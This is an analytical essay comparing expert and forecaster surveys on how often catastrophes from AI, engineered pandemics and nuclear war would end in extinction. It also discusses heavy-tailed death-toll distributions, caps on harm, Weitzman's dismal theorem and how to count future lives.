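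Suppose a forecaster gives threat A a 10% chance of killing at least a billion people this century and a 1% chance of killing everyone, and gives threat B chances of 2% and 1%. The two threats are equally likely to cause extinction, but B is more severe if a catastrophe happens, because one in two catastrophes from B would end in extinction, compared with one in ten from A.

Dividing one probability by the other removes much of the disagreement about likelihood. A forecaster who doubts that anyone will build very capable AI this century will give both outcomes low probabilities, but the ratio may be as high as anyone else's. The method works only if both probabilities cover the same cause and period and come from the same people. It also doesn't identify a worst plausible case, since anyone who gives extinction a probability above zero accepts that it is possible.

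Most surveys publish medians, and the ratio of two medians can be misleading. Suppose three experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 50%, 10% and 6%, and the chance of extinction at 5%, 1% and 6%. The first two think one catastrophe in ten would end in extinction, and the third thinks all of them would. But dividing the median for extinction (5%) by the median for catastrophe (10%) gives one in two, which none of the experts believes.

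### The Oxford survey of 2008

In July 2008, participants at a conference in Oxford guessed the chances of various disasters before 2100, including pandemics, nuclear war and disasters caused by AI. Millett and Snyder-Beattie later used the pandemic answers. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives the median answers for three sizes of disaster. The last two columns of the table show the ratios between these medians.

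| Cause | 1 million dead | 1 billion dead | Extinction | Million to billion | Billion to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 33% | 20% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 33% | 10% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 8% | 1% |

Engineered pandemics and nuclear wars have the same median estimates as each other for a million deaths and for a billion, and differ only at extinction. For AI, the medians for a billion deaths and for extinction are equal, which suggests that respondents expected an AI able to kill a billion people to kill everyone. They still expected half of the AI disasters that killed at least a million people to kill fewer than a billion.

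Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, but some people may have left a box blank because they thought the probability was zero. If they did so most often for extinction, the published ratios are too high. Sandberg and Bostrom also do not say how many people answered. The nuclear question covers the total killed in all nuclear wars, while the pandemic questions cover a single event. Several limited nuclear wars could together kill a billion people without any of them threatening extinction, which would make nuclear war look less severe than if the question covered only one war.

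Sandberg and Bostrom invited respondents to name other threats, and several suggested a totalitarian world government. A death count would not capture how severe that would be.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament that Karger and colleagues describe is much better documented. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and published the results in 2023. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The table shows median forecasts for 2100.

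| Cause | Group | Respondents | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 88 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 29–30 | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 88 | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 13 | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| Engineered pathogen | Superforecasters | 73 | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Engineered pathogen | Biorisk experts | 7 | 3% | 1% | 33% |

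The superforecasters thought AI was slightly more than half as likely as nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe, but about five times as likely to cause extinction. By their figures, an AI catastrophe is therefore nearly ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction.

On AI, the two groups disagree far more about likelihood than about severity. The experts' probabilities are about six and eight times as high as the superforecasters', but the ratios, 25% and 18%, are close. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that forecasters who doubted the severity mostly pointed to logistics. They argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Forecasters on the other side argued, as Yudkowsky and Soares later did, that an AI's work could, as a side effect, destroy what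 people need to survive.

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely) had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The original figures were therefore low partly because participants doubted that such AI would exist in time, which is a separate question from how much harm it could do.

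The forecasts for nuclear war show the opposite pattern. The experts' figure is twice the superforecasters' for a catastrophe but more than seven times theirs for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of a nuclear conflict. Some forecasters believed that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Many also pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere.

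The groups differ most on engineered pathogens. Their catastrophe forecasts are within a factor of four of each other, but the experts think extinction is a hundred times as likely as the other group does. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, explains that the organisers kept these two questions out of the main tournament because a written discussion might have spread dangerous information. Participants answered them in separate surveys without giving reasons or debating, so nobody can check why seven experts expect one catastrophe in three to end in extinction.

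The main tournament did ask about an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, which allows a comparison at three sizes:

| Group | Over 1% killed | Over 10% killed | Extinction | 1% to 10% | 10% to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 0.8% | 0.01% | 20% | 1.3% |
| Biorisk experts | 10.25% | 3% | 1% | 29% | 33% |

The superforecasters' figures are consistent with each step up in severity being harder to reach than the last. The experts think a disaster that has killed 1% of people has some chance of going on to kill 10%, and that one that has killed 10% has a slightly higher chance of going on to kill everyone. This could be a considered view if they expect the worst pathogens to come from people trying to kill everyone. But the experts' median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing over 100,000 people by 2050 was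 zero. Williams suggests that respondents may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for specific routes to disaster, or that the experts had in mind a route the questions missed, such as release by an AI.

The superforecasters changed their view of severity during the tournament. Their forecast for extinction from an engineered pathogen fell by about a factor of ten, while their forecast for a catastrophe stayed about the same. The experts' extinction forecast rose slightly.

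The ratio also depends on the period covered. The superforecasters' ratio for AI is 1% for 2030, 4% for 2050 and 18% for 2100. A rise is reasonable, because later systems could be more powerful. But their ratio for nuclear weapons also rises, from 0.2% to 1.9%, although they expected the number of warheads to grow only from 12,700 in 2024 to 13,500 in 2040. Timing may explain part of this, because some of the people who would starve after a war in 2029 would still be alive at the end of 2030.

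Forecasts beyond 2030 could not be checked soon, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. The 16 superforecasters who did this best gave AI a ratio of 5%, and the best five AI experts gave 8%, so the most successful fifth of each group expected AI catastrophes to be less severe than their colleagues did. Hadshar warns against reading too much into these lower forecasts, because superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another. The top scorers may have done well simply because they knew their colleagues' opinions.

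The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 short-term questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and experts did about equally well. The record so far therefore gives raters no good reason to prefer either group's ratios. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* says that the answers due by 2030 will help show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term threats.

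### Metaculus's Ragnarök questions

The forecasting site Metaculus asks for the ratio directly in its Ragnarök question series. Users estimate the chance that the world's population will fall by at least 10% this century, then the chance that a particular threat would be the cause. They also estimate how likely the fall would be to reach 95% if that threat caused it.

Grilo (2022), in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, collected the answers as they stood in October 2022. Users gave a fall of 10% from any cause a probability of about 32%, and gave AI, nuclear war and synthetic biology a 30% chance each of being responsible. Each threat therefore had the same probability of causing a catastrophe:

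32% × 30% ≈ 9.6%

Users expected the catastrophes to differ only in severity. They thought that 75% of AI catastrophes would go on to kill at least 95% of humanity, compared with 9% of those from synthetic biology and 4% of those from nuclear war.

A loss of 95% would leave survivors, so Grilo added estimates of whether they would die out, drawing partly on the researcher Luisa Rodriguez. If more than 95% of people died but infrastructure and climate were intact, the chance of extinction would average 25%. If both were damaged, it would be 55%. On these assumptions, roughly 30% of AI catastrophes would lead to extinction, compared with 3% of nuclear ones and 2% of those from synthetic biology. Nuclear war now ranks slightly above synthetic biology because Grilo assumes that it would damage infrastructure, the climate or both, while a pandemic would damage neither.

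Some of the Metaculus answers contradict one another. Users put the chance of AI killing 95% of humanity at 7.2%, but the chance of losing 95% from any cause at only 4.2%. Grilo also reports that several members of Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, had concerns about relying on Metaculus for these questions. Hadshar's later comparison lists Metaculus figures of 3.99% for an AI catastrophe and 1.9% for the outcome nearest to extinction. Both are far lower than in October 2022, and the second is 48% of the first, down from 75%.

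### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The ratio method can't be used on the results that Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026, because their scale has no level of harm above the one that starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts they surveyed came from 37 countries and began answering in September 2025. Between 34 and 163 of them rated each risk, and 214 completed all three rounds.

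Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, assuming governments and companies added no new safeguards. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity on the 1-to-5 scale. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
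| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | Between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems that have or acquire abilities such as deception, weapons design or copying themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own goals. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate human use. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI-assisted bioweapon could fit both categories, so experts may have been thinking of the same disaster when they gave two of the highest scores.

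In the mitigation scenario, organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Average severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for every risk, and the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities fell by nearly half. All 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

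Saeri and colleagues kept the scenario's description short to avoid steering the answers, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. The fall could also mean that safeguards make a disaster less likely, less harmful or both. The financial threshold may help explain why environmental harm and unemployment are among the five. A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output, so either harm could reach the top level without killing a million people.

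If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how correlated the risks are. It would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18) if they were independent and 10% if a single underlying event would cause all of them together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

They also report means, which a minority of high estimates can raise considerably. If 80 out of 100 experts gave a risk a 2% chance of catastrophic harm and the other 20 gave it 42%, the mean would be 10%, five times the estimate most of them gave. The study did find that experts disagreed about severity most sharply over the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

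MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's results page, says that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is true of a disaster that kills a million people, but the 10% also includes events that cause financial losses no larger than Hurricane Katrina's.

The study has drawn little outside criticism so far. In a comment on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a summary by one of the researchers, Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if the questions covered every source of risk instead of only AI. If the answer is "not much", he suggested, experts may be associating AI with dangers that already existed, simply because AI is becoming part of everything. For example, if cyberattacks had a 15% chance of causing $100 billion in losses without AI and a 21% chance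 with it, AI would add six percentage points. The study can't separate that added risk from the risk that would exist without AI.

### Why the surveys disagree

The next table collects the ratios for the three threats. Each is the share of catastrophes expected to reach the larger size.

| Source | Catastrophe | Larger harm | AI | Engineered pathogen | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2008 | 1 billion dead | Extinction | 100% | 20% | 10% |
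| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% dead in five years | Under 5,000 people left | 18% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Over 10% dead in five years | Under 5,000 people left | 25% | 33% | 6.9% |
| Metaculus, 2022 | Population falls by 10% | Population falls by 95% | 75% | 9% | 4% |

AI ranks first in every row except the tournament experts', where the figure for pathogens depends on seven people. The figure for AI is always higher than the one for nuclear war, by a factor of about 4 to 19. The evidence that AI ranks above nuclear war is much stronger than the evidence for any single percentage.

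Some of the variation comes from the thresholds. By the Oxford survey's estimates, extinction would follow 20% of engineered pandemics that kill a billion people but only 7% of those that kill a million, even though the same people answered both questions. Thresholds also explain much of the apparent gap between the Delphi study and the tournament. The tournament's AI experts gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and its superforecasters gave 0.01%, but a catastrophe there meant about 800 million deaths. In the Delphi study, it meant a million deaths or a large financial loss. Dividing 0.35% by the Delphi study's 21.5% would not show how often a Delphi catastrophe would grow to the tournament's size, because the two panels answered different questions three years apart.

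None of the panels is a random sample of experts. People who attend a conference on global catastrophe or volunteer to rate AI risks probably worry about them more than their colleagues do. In the Delphi study, 79% of participants came from Europe or North America. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out. *The Extinction Tournament* quotes a complaint from Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took AI risk more seriously than most, that he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants.

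Extinction probabilities are also too small for anyone to calibrate. The superforecasters gave extinction from AI by 2030 a probability of 0.0001%, or one in a million. Checking the accuracy of such forecasts would take millions of similar ones, and people have little practice at telling one in a million from one in ten thousand. When the organisers asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, the estimates fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject, but nobody had tested this.

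Dividing two such numbers usually adds to the uncertainty. If E is the probability of extinction and C the probability of a catastrophe, the variance of the ratio on a logarithmic scale is:

Var(log E/C) = Var(log E) + Var(log C) − 2 Cov(log E, log C)

If each probability is typically wrong by a factor of 3 and the errors are independent, the ratio is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.7. The AI experts' 25% could then easily be 5%, or as high as 100%. The uncertainty is smaller if the errors go in the same direction. They probably do to some extent, since tournament participants with high forecasts for AI also tended to have high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who exaggerates every danger may exaggerate both probabilities, and dividing one by the other cancels part of the error.

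The ratios of extinction to catastrophe are most fragile when the estimates behind them are very small. If the superforecasters' median for extinction from an engineered pathogen were 0.1% instead of 0.01%, their ratio would rise from 1.3% to 12.5%, and they would rank pathogens well above nuclear war instead of slightly below it. Surveys could avoid both the division and the problem with medians if they asked each person directly how often a catastrophe would end in extinction and published the individual answers, though this would not make anyone better at judging events that have never happened.

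## Whether the harm has a ceiling

Forecasters disagree about how often a catastrophe would end in extinction, partly because they disagree about whether anything would stop it first. Raters have to take a position on this before they choose a worst case. Some cap the harm below extinction, for example at the deaths of half of humanity, because they expect many people to survive whatever happens. Others cap it at 8.3 billion deaths, the whole present population. Others set no cap, because extinction would also prevent future lives and some outcomes could be worse than extinction.

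Even the population cap of 8.3 billion deaths strictly applies only to sudden events. About 130 million people are born each year, so a disaster that kept killing for a century could also kill people not yet born, and its death toll could in principle exceed the cap.

### Arguments for a low cap

People live on remote islands and in almost every climate on Earth. As ÓhÉigeartaigh points out, a catastrophe that caused human extinction would have to kill virtually everyone in all these places and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. Distance protects people well against hazards that strike particular places or travel with their victims, such as bombs and most diseases. It helps little against a change to the whole planet, such as the deliberate release of powerful greenhouse gases that RAND considered. Unlike a natural hazard, an adversary could also search for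 survivors.

Supporters of a low cap also expect survivors to recover. If a disaster killed 99% of humanity, the remaining 83 million people would grow back to 8.3 billion in about 460 years at 1% growth a year. At 0.1% a year, which is faster than humanity grew for most of its history, it would take about 4,600 years. The survivors would inherit books, tools, seeds and livestock. Farming began independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, which suggests that survivors would manage to restart it.

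It is less certain that survivors could rebuild industry, because the Industrial Revolution happened only once and used coal near the surface, most of which has since been mined. The philosopher William MacAskill is fairly optimistic about recovery in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), but he wants to leave the remaining easily reached coal in the ground, partly so that survivors could use it. Past recoveries are also an imperfect guide. Survivors of the Black Death still had their fields, animals and trading partners, all of which might be lost in a mirror bacteria disaster, and the bacteria would still be in the soil. The case for recovery is therefore much stronger for a pandemic that harms only people than for a hazard that persists.

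People would also respond while the disaster was happening. They would isolate themselves, ration food, look for treatments and switch machines off. But some hazards damage the response itself. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the United Nations disaster agency, used a survey of specialists to identify which of 302 hazards on an official list could grow into a global catastrophe. It identified ten, including deadly pandemics, nuclear winter and infrastructure disruption, and added climate change and AI as processes that could create or amplify other hazards. Among other shared features, these threats bypass established response and recovery capacity and erode trust and cooperation. An intelligent adversary could do both on purpose, and could change its methods once it saw which defences worked.

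The lack of any precedent is the weakest argument for a low cap on the harm from new technology. In 1940, no single bomb had come close to killing 10,000 people. Five years later, one killed at least 70,000 in Hiroshima. A cap based on earlier bombs would have been far too low, because the physicists who designed the atomic bomb had no reason to copy earlier designs. Extinction also has precedents outside our own species. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, note that *Homo sapiens* probably drove some other human species to extinction.

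Disasters can also combine. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, about 250 million years ago, involved warming and oceans that became more acidic and lost oxygen. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs struck a world that huge volcanic eruptions had already damaged. Today, a disaster that cut off power and food supplies would quickly make cities uninhabitable, and a society recovering from nuclear war might be unable to deflect an asteroid.

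Even so, repeated disasters would not easily cause extinction. If each one killed 90% of the people still alive, six in a row would leave 8,300 survivors, possibly enough for the species to recover. The danger is much greater if each disaster makes the next one deadlier, for example because survivors have lost their hospitals and food stores. ÓhÉigeartaigh still considers extinction "a very high bar" even for several threats combined.

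These arguments are good reasons to expect survivors and to put the central estimate well below extinction, but none of them establishes a maximum number of deaths. A rater who caps the deaths from a new technology at 4 billion needs to explain what would protect the other 4.3 billion people.

### What 200,000 years of survival can show

Humanity has survived every natural hazard for at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used this fact to limit how high the natural risk of extinction could be. If the risk is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving for t years is:

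P(survival) = e^(−μt)

With an extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had about a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so a rate that high is almost impossible to reconcile with our survival. With a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been 10%, so the true risk is probably lower. Counting from 2 million years ago, when the genus *Homo* appeared, the risk that gives a 10% chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000 a year.

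One objection is that a long record of survival might just mean that our ancestors were lucky, since nobody would be here to count the years if they had died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models of how long a species takes to become capable of science. In models where that depends on a single chance event, this survivorship bias never raises the bounds by more than a factor of two. This is because, if extinction were common, most of the species that survived to develop science would have done so early and would have a short record. The bias is severe only if science nearly always takes close to 200,000 years to develop. They find this implausible, partly because some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread elsewhere.

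The calculation limits how likely natural extinction is, but not how severe a natural disaster could be. It also applies only to hazards that have stayed the same or become weaker. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, so the same formula with a 10% chance of survival gives:

μ = 2.3 ÷ 81 ≈ 0.028, or about 1 in 35 a year

The record of survival since 1945 rules out only risks higher than that, so it offers little reassurance. For a technology that nobody has built yet, such as mirror life or an AI far more capable than humans, t is zero and the formula does not rule out any level of risk.

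Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. They illustrate this with President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was at least one in three. If 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars caused extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 was about 1 in 3,000, more than four times their highest bound for natural risks. The result depends heavily on the assumed 1 in 1,000. With Luke Oman's upper estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction from a severe nuclear winter, the risk would be 1 in 30,000, below that bound.

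The bound may not fully cover natural hazards either. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Baum's warning that the bound ignores how old threats could interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. An eruption that early humans survived by moving elsewhere could today cut off food to cities of 20 million people.

### How a cap changes the average

Where harm has a heavy tail, the average depends strongly on where the tail ends. The power law that researchers fitted to chemical and biological attacks is one case of a general formula for the chance that an event kills more than x people:

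P(X > x) = (x₀/x)^a

Here x₀ is the size of the smallest event that counts, and a lower value of a means a heavier tail. If a is 0.5, an event 100 times as large is only 10 times as rare, so events of that size add 10 times as much to the average. The contributions keep growing with size, so without a cap the average is infinite. If a is 1, an event 100 times as large is 100 times as rare, so events at each scale add the same amount, and without a cap these equal amounts still add up to infinity. The average is finite without a cap only if a is greater than 1.

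With a cap, c, the average can be found by adding up the chances of exceeding each possible death toll:

mean = x₀ + ∫ (x₀/x)^a dx, from x₀ to c

When a is 0.5, this simplifies to:

mean = 2√(x₀ × c) − x₀

In a hypothetical example, a type of disaster always kills at least 1 million people, a = 0.5, and deaths are capped at 8 billion, roughly the number of people alive. Any event that the curve would place above the cap counts as exactly 8 billion deaths.

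mean = 2√(1 million × 8 billion) − 1 million ≈ 178 million

chance of reaching the cap = (1 million ÷ 8 billion)^0.5 ≈ 1.1%

contribution of those events = 1.1% × 8 billion ≈ 89 million

Half of the average therefore comes from about one event in ninety. The table shows what happens with lower caps.

| Cap | Events that reach the cap | Mean deaths | Share of the mean from those events |
|---|---|---|---|
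| 80 million | 11% | 17 million | 53% |
| 800 million | 3.5% | 56 million | 51% |
| 8 billion | 1.1% | 178 million | 50% |

Cutting the cap by a factor of 100 cuts the average by a factor of about 10. In every row, half of all events kill fewer than 4 million people. Two analysts could therefore agree about ordinary disasters of this type and still publish averages of 17 million and 178 million deaths because they assumed different caps.

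Past events would do little to settle the argument. In a record of 50 such disasters, there is a 57% chance that none reached 8 billion deaths, so the average of the recorded events would probably be far below the true average. A disaster that did kill 8 billion people would also be missing from any record, because no one would be left to keep one.

The mean also depends on how the cap is applied. An analyst could treat events above 8 billion deaths as impossible and rescale the rest of the curve, instead of counting each of them as 8 billion deaths. The mean would then halve to about 89 million deaths, with the same cap and the same value of a.

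### The record of past pandemics

Real pandemics may have a tail almost as heavy as the invented one. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to the early months of COVID-19. The median toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for about 39% of all the deaths. For epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, Cirillo and Taleb estimated a tail equivalent to a = 0.62, so the average toll would be infinite unless something capped the number of deaths.

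Cirillo and Taleb capped the possible deaths from an epidemic at the world's population, then 7.7 billion. They stretched the scale of deaths so that 7.7 billion became infinity, fitted a power law to the stretched figures, and converted the result back. The stretching barely affects the figures for past epidemics, because even the Black Death killed far fewer people than the cap. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, this method gave a mean of 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. Cirillo and Taleb concluded that governments should plan for extremes, and that an average outcome is a poor basis for policy.

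They also tested whether poor records could explain the heavy tail. They changed each death toll at random by up to 20%, and separately removed up to seven epidemics at a time, repeating each test 10,000 times. The tail stayed heavy enough throughout to give an infinite average. But the 95% confidence interval for the original estimate of a runs from about 0.4 to 1.7, and values above 1 would give a finite average even without a cap.

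*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the data and found that a log-normal curve, which also allows for very large events but has a finite average, fits them just as well. The estimate of *a* also rises with the size of the epidemics included, from 0.34 for those above about 33,000 deaths to 0.45 for those above 360,000 and past 1 for the very largest. A true power law would give roughly the same value each time.

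Removing epidemics at random also can't correct for those that historians never recorded or that the data set missed. The data set contains only one epidemic between 750 and 1450, the Black Death, but eleven since 2008. Corral found ten Spanish epidemics missing from it that each killed more than 10,000 people.

The log-normal curve has a finite average, but that average can still be large. On this curve, an epidemic that has already killed 1 million people will go on to kill another 109 million on average. Among the 18 recorded epidemics that reached that size, the average was another 21 million. Corral considers the higher figure exaggerated and presents the calculation as a mathematical exercise.

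Theory also gives a reason to expect a heavy tail. In a simple model where R, the average number of people each patient infects, is exactly 1, the death tolls follow a power law with a = 0.5, as in the invented example. People tend to take precautions as deaths rise, which pushes R down towards 1 in a large epidemic. The public response that some people rely on to limit the harm could therefore leave a heavy tail if it only just works. Corral calls this picture highly idealised, and a stronger response would end the epidemic sooner.

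Cirillo and Taleb's method of capping deaths places an unexpectedly large share of events close to the death of everyone on Earth. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, finds no physical reason for this. The table gives the average death toll for epidemics above 200,000 deaths under different assumptions about how the tail ends, with a = 0.62 and a population of 8 billion.

| How the tail ends | Mean deaths |
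|---|---|
| All larger events count as 8 billion deaths | 29.9 million |
| Cirillo and Taleb's method | 26.5 million |
| Events above 8 billion are impossible | 18.3 million |
| Gradual decline, on a scale of 800 million deaths | 6.6 million |
| Gradual decline, on a scale of 80 million deaths | 2.7 million |

Most of these curves are nearly identical up to about a billion deaths. With 72 epidemics, there is only about a 1% chance that even one would be large enough to tell them apart. Corral concludes that calculating the average is pointless, because the result depends mostly on which curve the analyst chooses. He also thinks the world's population is a poor upper bound for a natural epidemic, since a disease doesn't necessarily reach everyone.

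That last objection is reasonable for natural diseases, but someone designing a pathogen might remove whatever stopped earlier ones. The historical record is therefore good reason to expect some pandemics to be far deadlier than most, but it is almost no guide to how deadly an engineered one could be.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists have had a similar argument about climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman argued that, under certain conditions, the expected loss from a catastrophe has no upper limit, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis cannot give a usable answer. He called this result the dismal theorem.

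The first of the theorem's two assumptions is that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. In a common version, its value rises a hundredfold each time income falls to a tenth, so at a thousandth of today's income it is worth a million times as much. The expected value of an extra dollar therefore stays finite only if each tenfold fall in income is more than a hundred times less likely than the one before.

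The other assumption is that scientists have to estimate both how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases and how far wrong that estimate could be. Weitzman showed that this second uncertainty fattens the tail, even after scientists have learned what they can from the data. The probability of ever-larger losses then falls too slowly to offset the rising value of a dollar. In theory, people should be willing to give up almost everything now to guarantee a little income in the worst case. He found that this effect could easily outweigh discounting, which gives less weight to later losses.

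Weitzman avoided an infinite result by capping the loss, in effect putting a value on the survival of civilisation. The expected loss then grows without bound as the cap rises. His theorem therefore shows how much a calculation can depend on a cap that nobody knows how to set, but it doesn't prove that harm is unlimited.

The climate economist Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing probability distributions, but found that the theorem's conditions don't hold in a wide range of uncertain situations. For the expected loss to be infinite, the distribution must have a fat tail and people must be so averse to risk that the loss grows without limit as income approaches zero. The expected loss is finite if the worst possible loss is finite.

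Nordhaus's reply is a convincing criticism of the theorem's infinite result. Taken literally, the theorem would also justify spending almost everything on preventing an asteroid impact, which no society does. But a finite loss can still be enormous, and a rater who replaces infinity with a finite figure has to justify it.

### Counting people who would never be born

The strongest case for going beyond 8.3 billion comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed the difference between the second and third was far greater than the difference between the first and second, though he thought most people would judge the opposite. The Earth should stay habitable for at least a billion years, and civilisation has existed for only a few thousand, so extinction would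 prevent nearly all of human history from taking place.

Bostrom put a number on this in 2013. If a billion people can live on the Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, the total is:

1 billion × 1 billion ÷ 100 = 10^16 lives

If 10^16 people could live in the future, they would outnumber the present population by 1.2 million to one. If their lives count as much as present ones, recovery matters far more than the initial death toll. If a disaster killed 99% of humanity and had a 1% chance of preventing recovery forever, the expected loss of future lives would be 10^14, about 12,000 times the 8.2 billion immediate deaths.

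Discounting greatly reduces these totals. At a rate of 1% a year, one death today counts as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now. The next table assumes that births would otherwise continue at 130 million a year, except in the last row, which uses Bostrom's figures. It counts each prevented birth as a death, which many people would reject.

| Assumption about future lives | Future lives lost | Total with 8.3 billion deaths |
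|---|---|---|
| They don't count | 0 | 8.3 billion |
| Discounted at 3% a year | 4.3 billion | 12.6 billion |
| Discounted at 1% a year | 13 billion | 21 billion |
| Discounted at 0.1% a year | 130 billion | 138 billion |
| No discount, for a billion years | 10 million billion | 10 million billion |

Economists have a good reason to discount future money, because people will probably be richer and need an extra dollar less, but that reason doesn't apply to lives. The economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that it was ethically indefensible to care less about people's welfare simply because they live later, and many philosophers agree.

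A better reason for discounting is that humanity might die out anyway. If it faces a 0.1% risk of extinction every year from other causes, it can expect to last only another thousand years, and preventing one catastrophe saves 130 billion future births on average instead of 10^16. If it faced only natural hazards, a risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, the figure would be about 113 trillion. Thorstad develops this objection in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). It is a problem for anyone who believes both that extinction is likely this century and that the future is enormously valuable, unless they also expect the risk to fall sharply later.

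Supporters of person-affecting ethics object that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who are never born don't miss anything. On this view, extinction would still be terrible for the 8.3 billion people who died, but only about 1% worse than the death of 99% of them. The view matches many people's intuition that helping people is more important than creating them.

The view has difficulty with choices that affect who is born. Suppose a government uses up a natural resource, and life is much harder 200 years later. A different policy would have changed which couples met and when they had children, so different people would be alive by then. The people living with the hardship would never have existed otherwise, and as long as their lives are worth living, it is hard to name anyone the policy made worse off. Yet most people think it did something wrong. Parfit called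 this the non-identity problem, and philosophers have no generally accepted solution. A rater therefore can't treat either 8.3 billion or 10^16 as the neutral choice.

Very large totals also lead to what philosophers call fanaticism, in which tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes override everything else. With 10^16 lives at stake, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would save 10,000 lives on average. By that arithmetic, it would be better than rescuing 9,000 people from a flood with certainty, although nobody can measure so small a change in probability. But fanaticism is hard to avoid without other strange results. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2021) shows that a consistent rule against fanaticism will sometimes turn down a vastly larger benefit because it is very slightly less likely.

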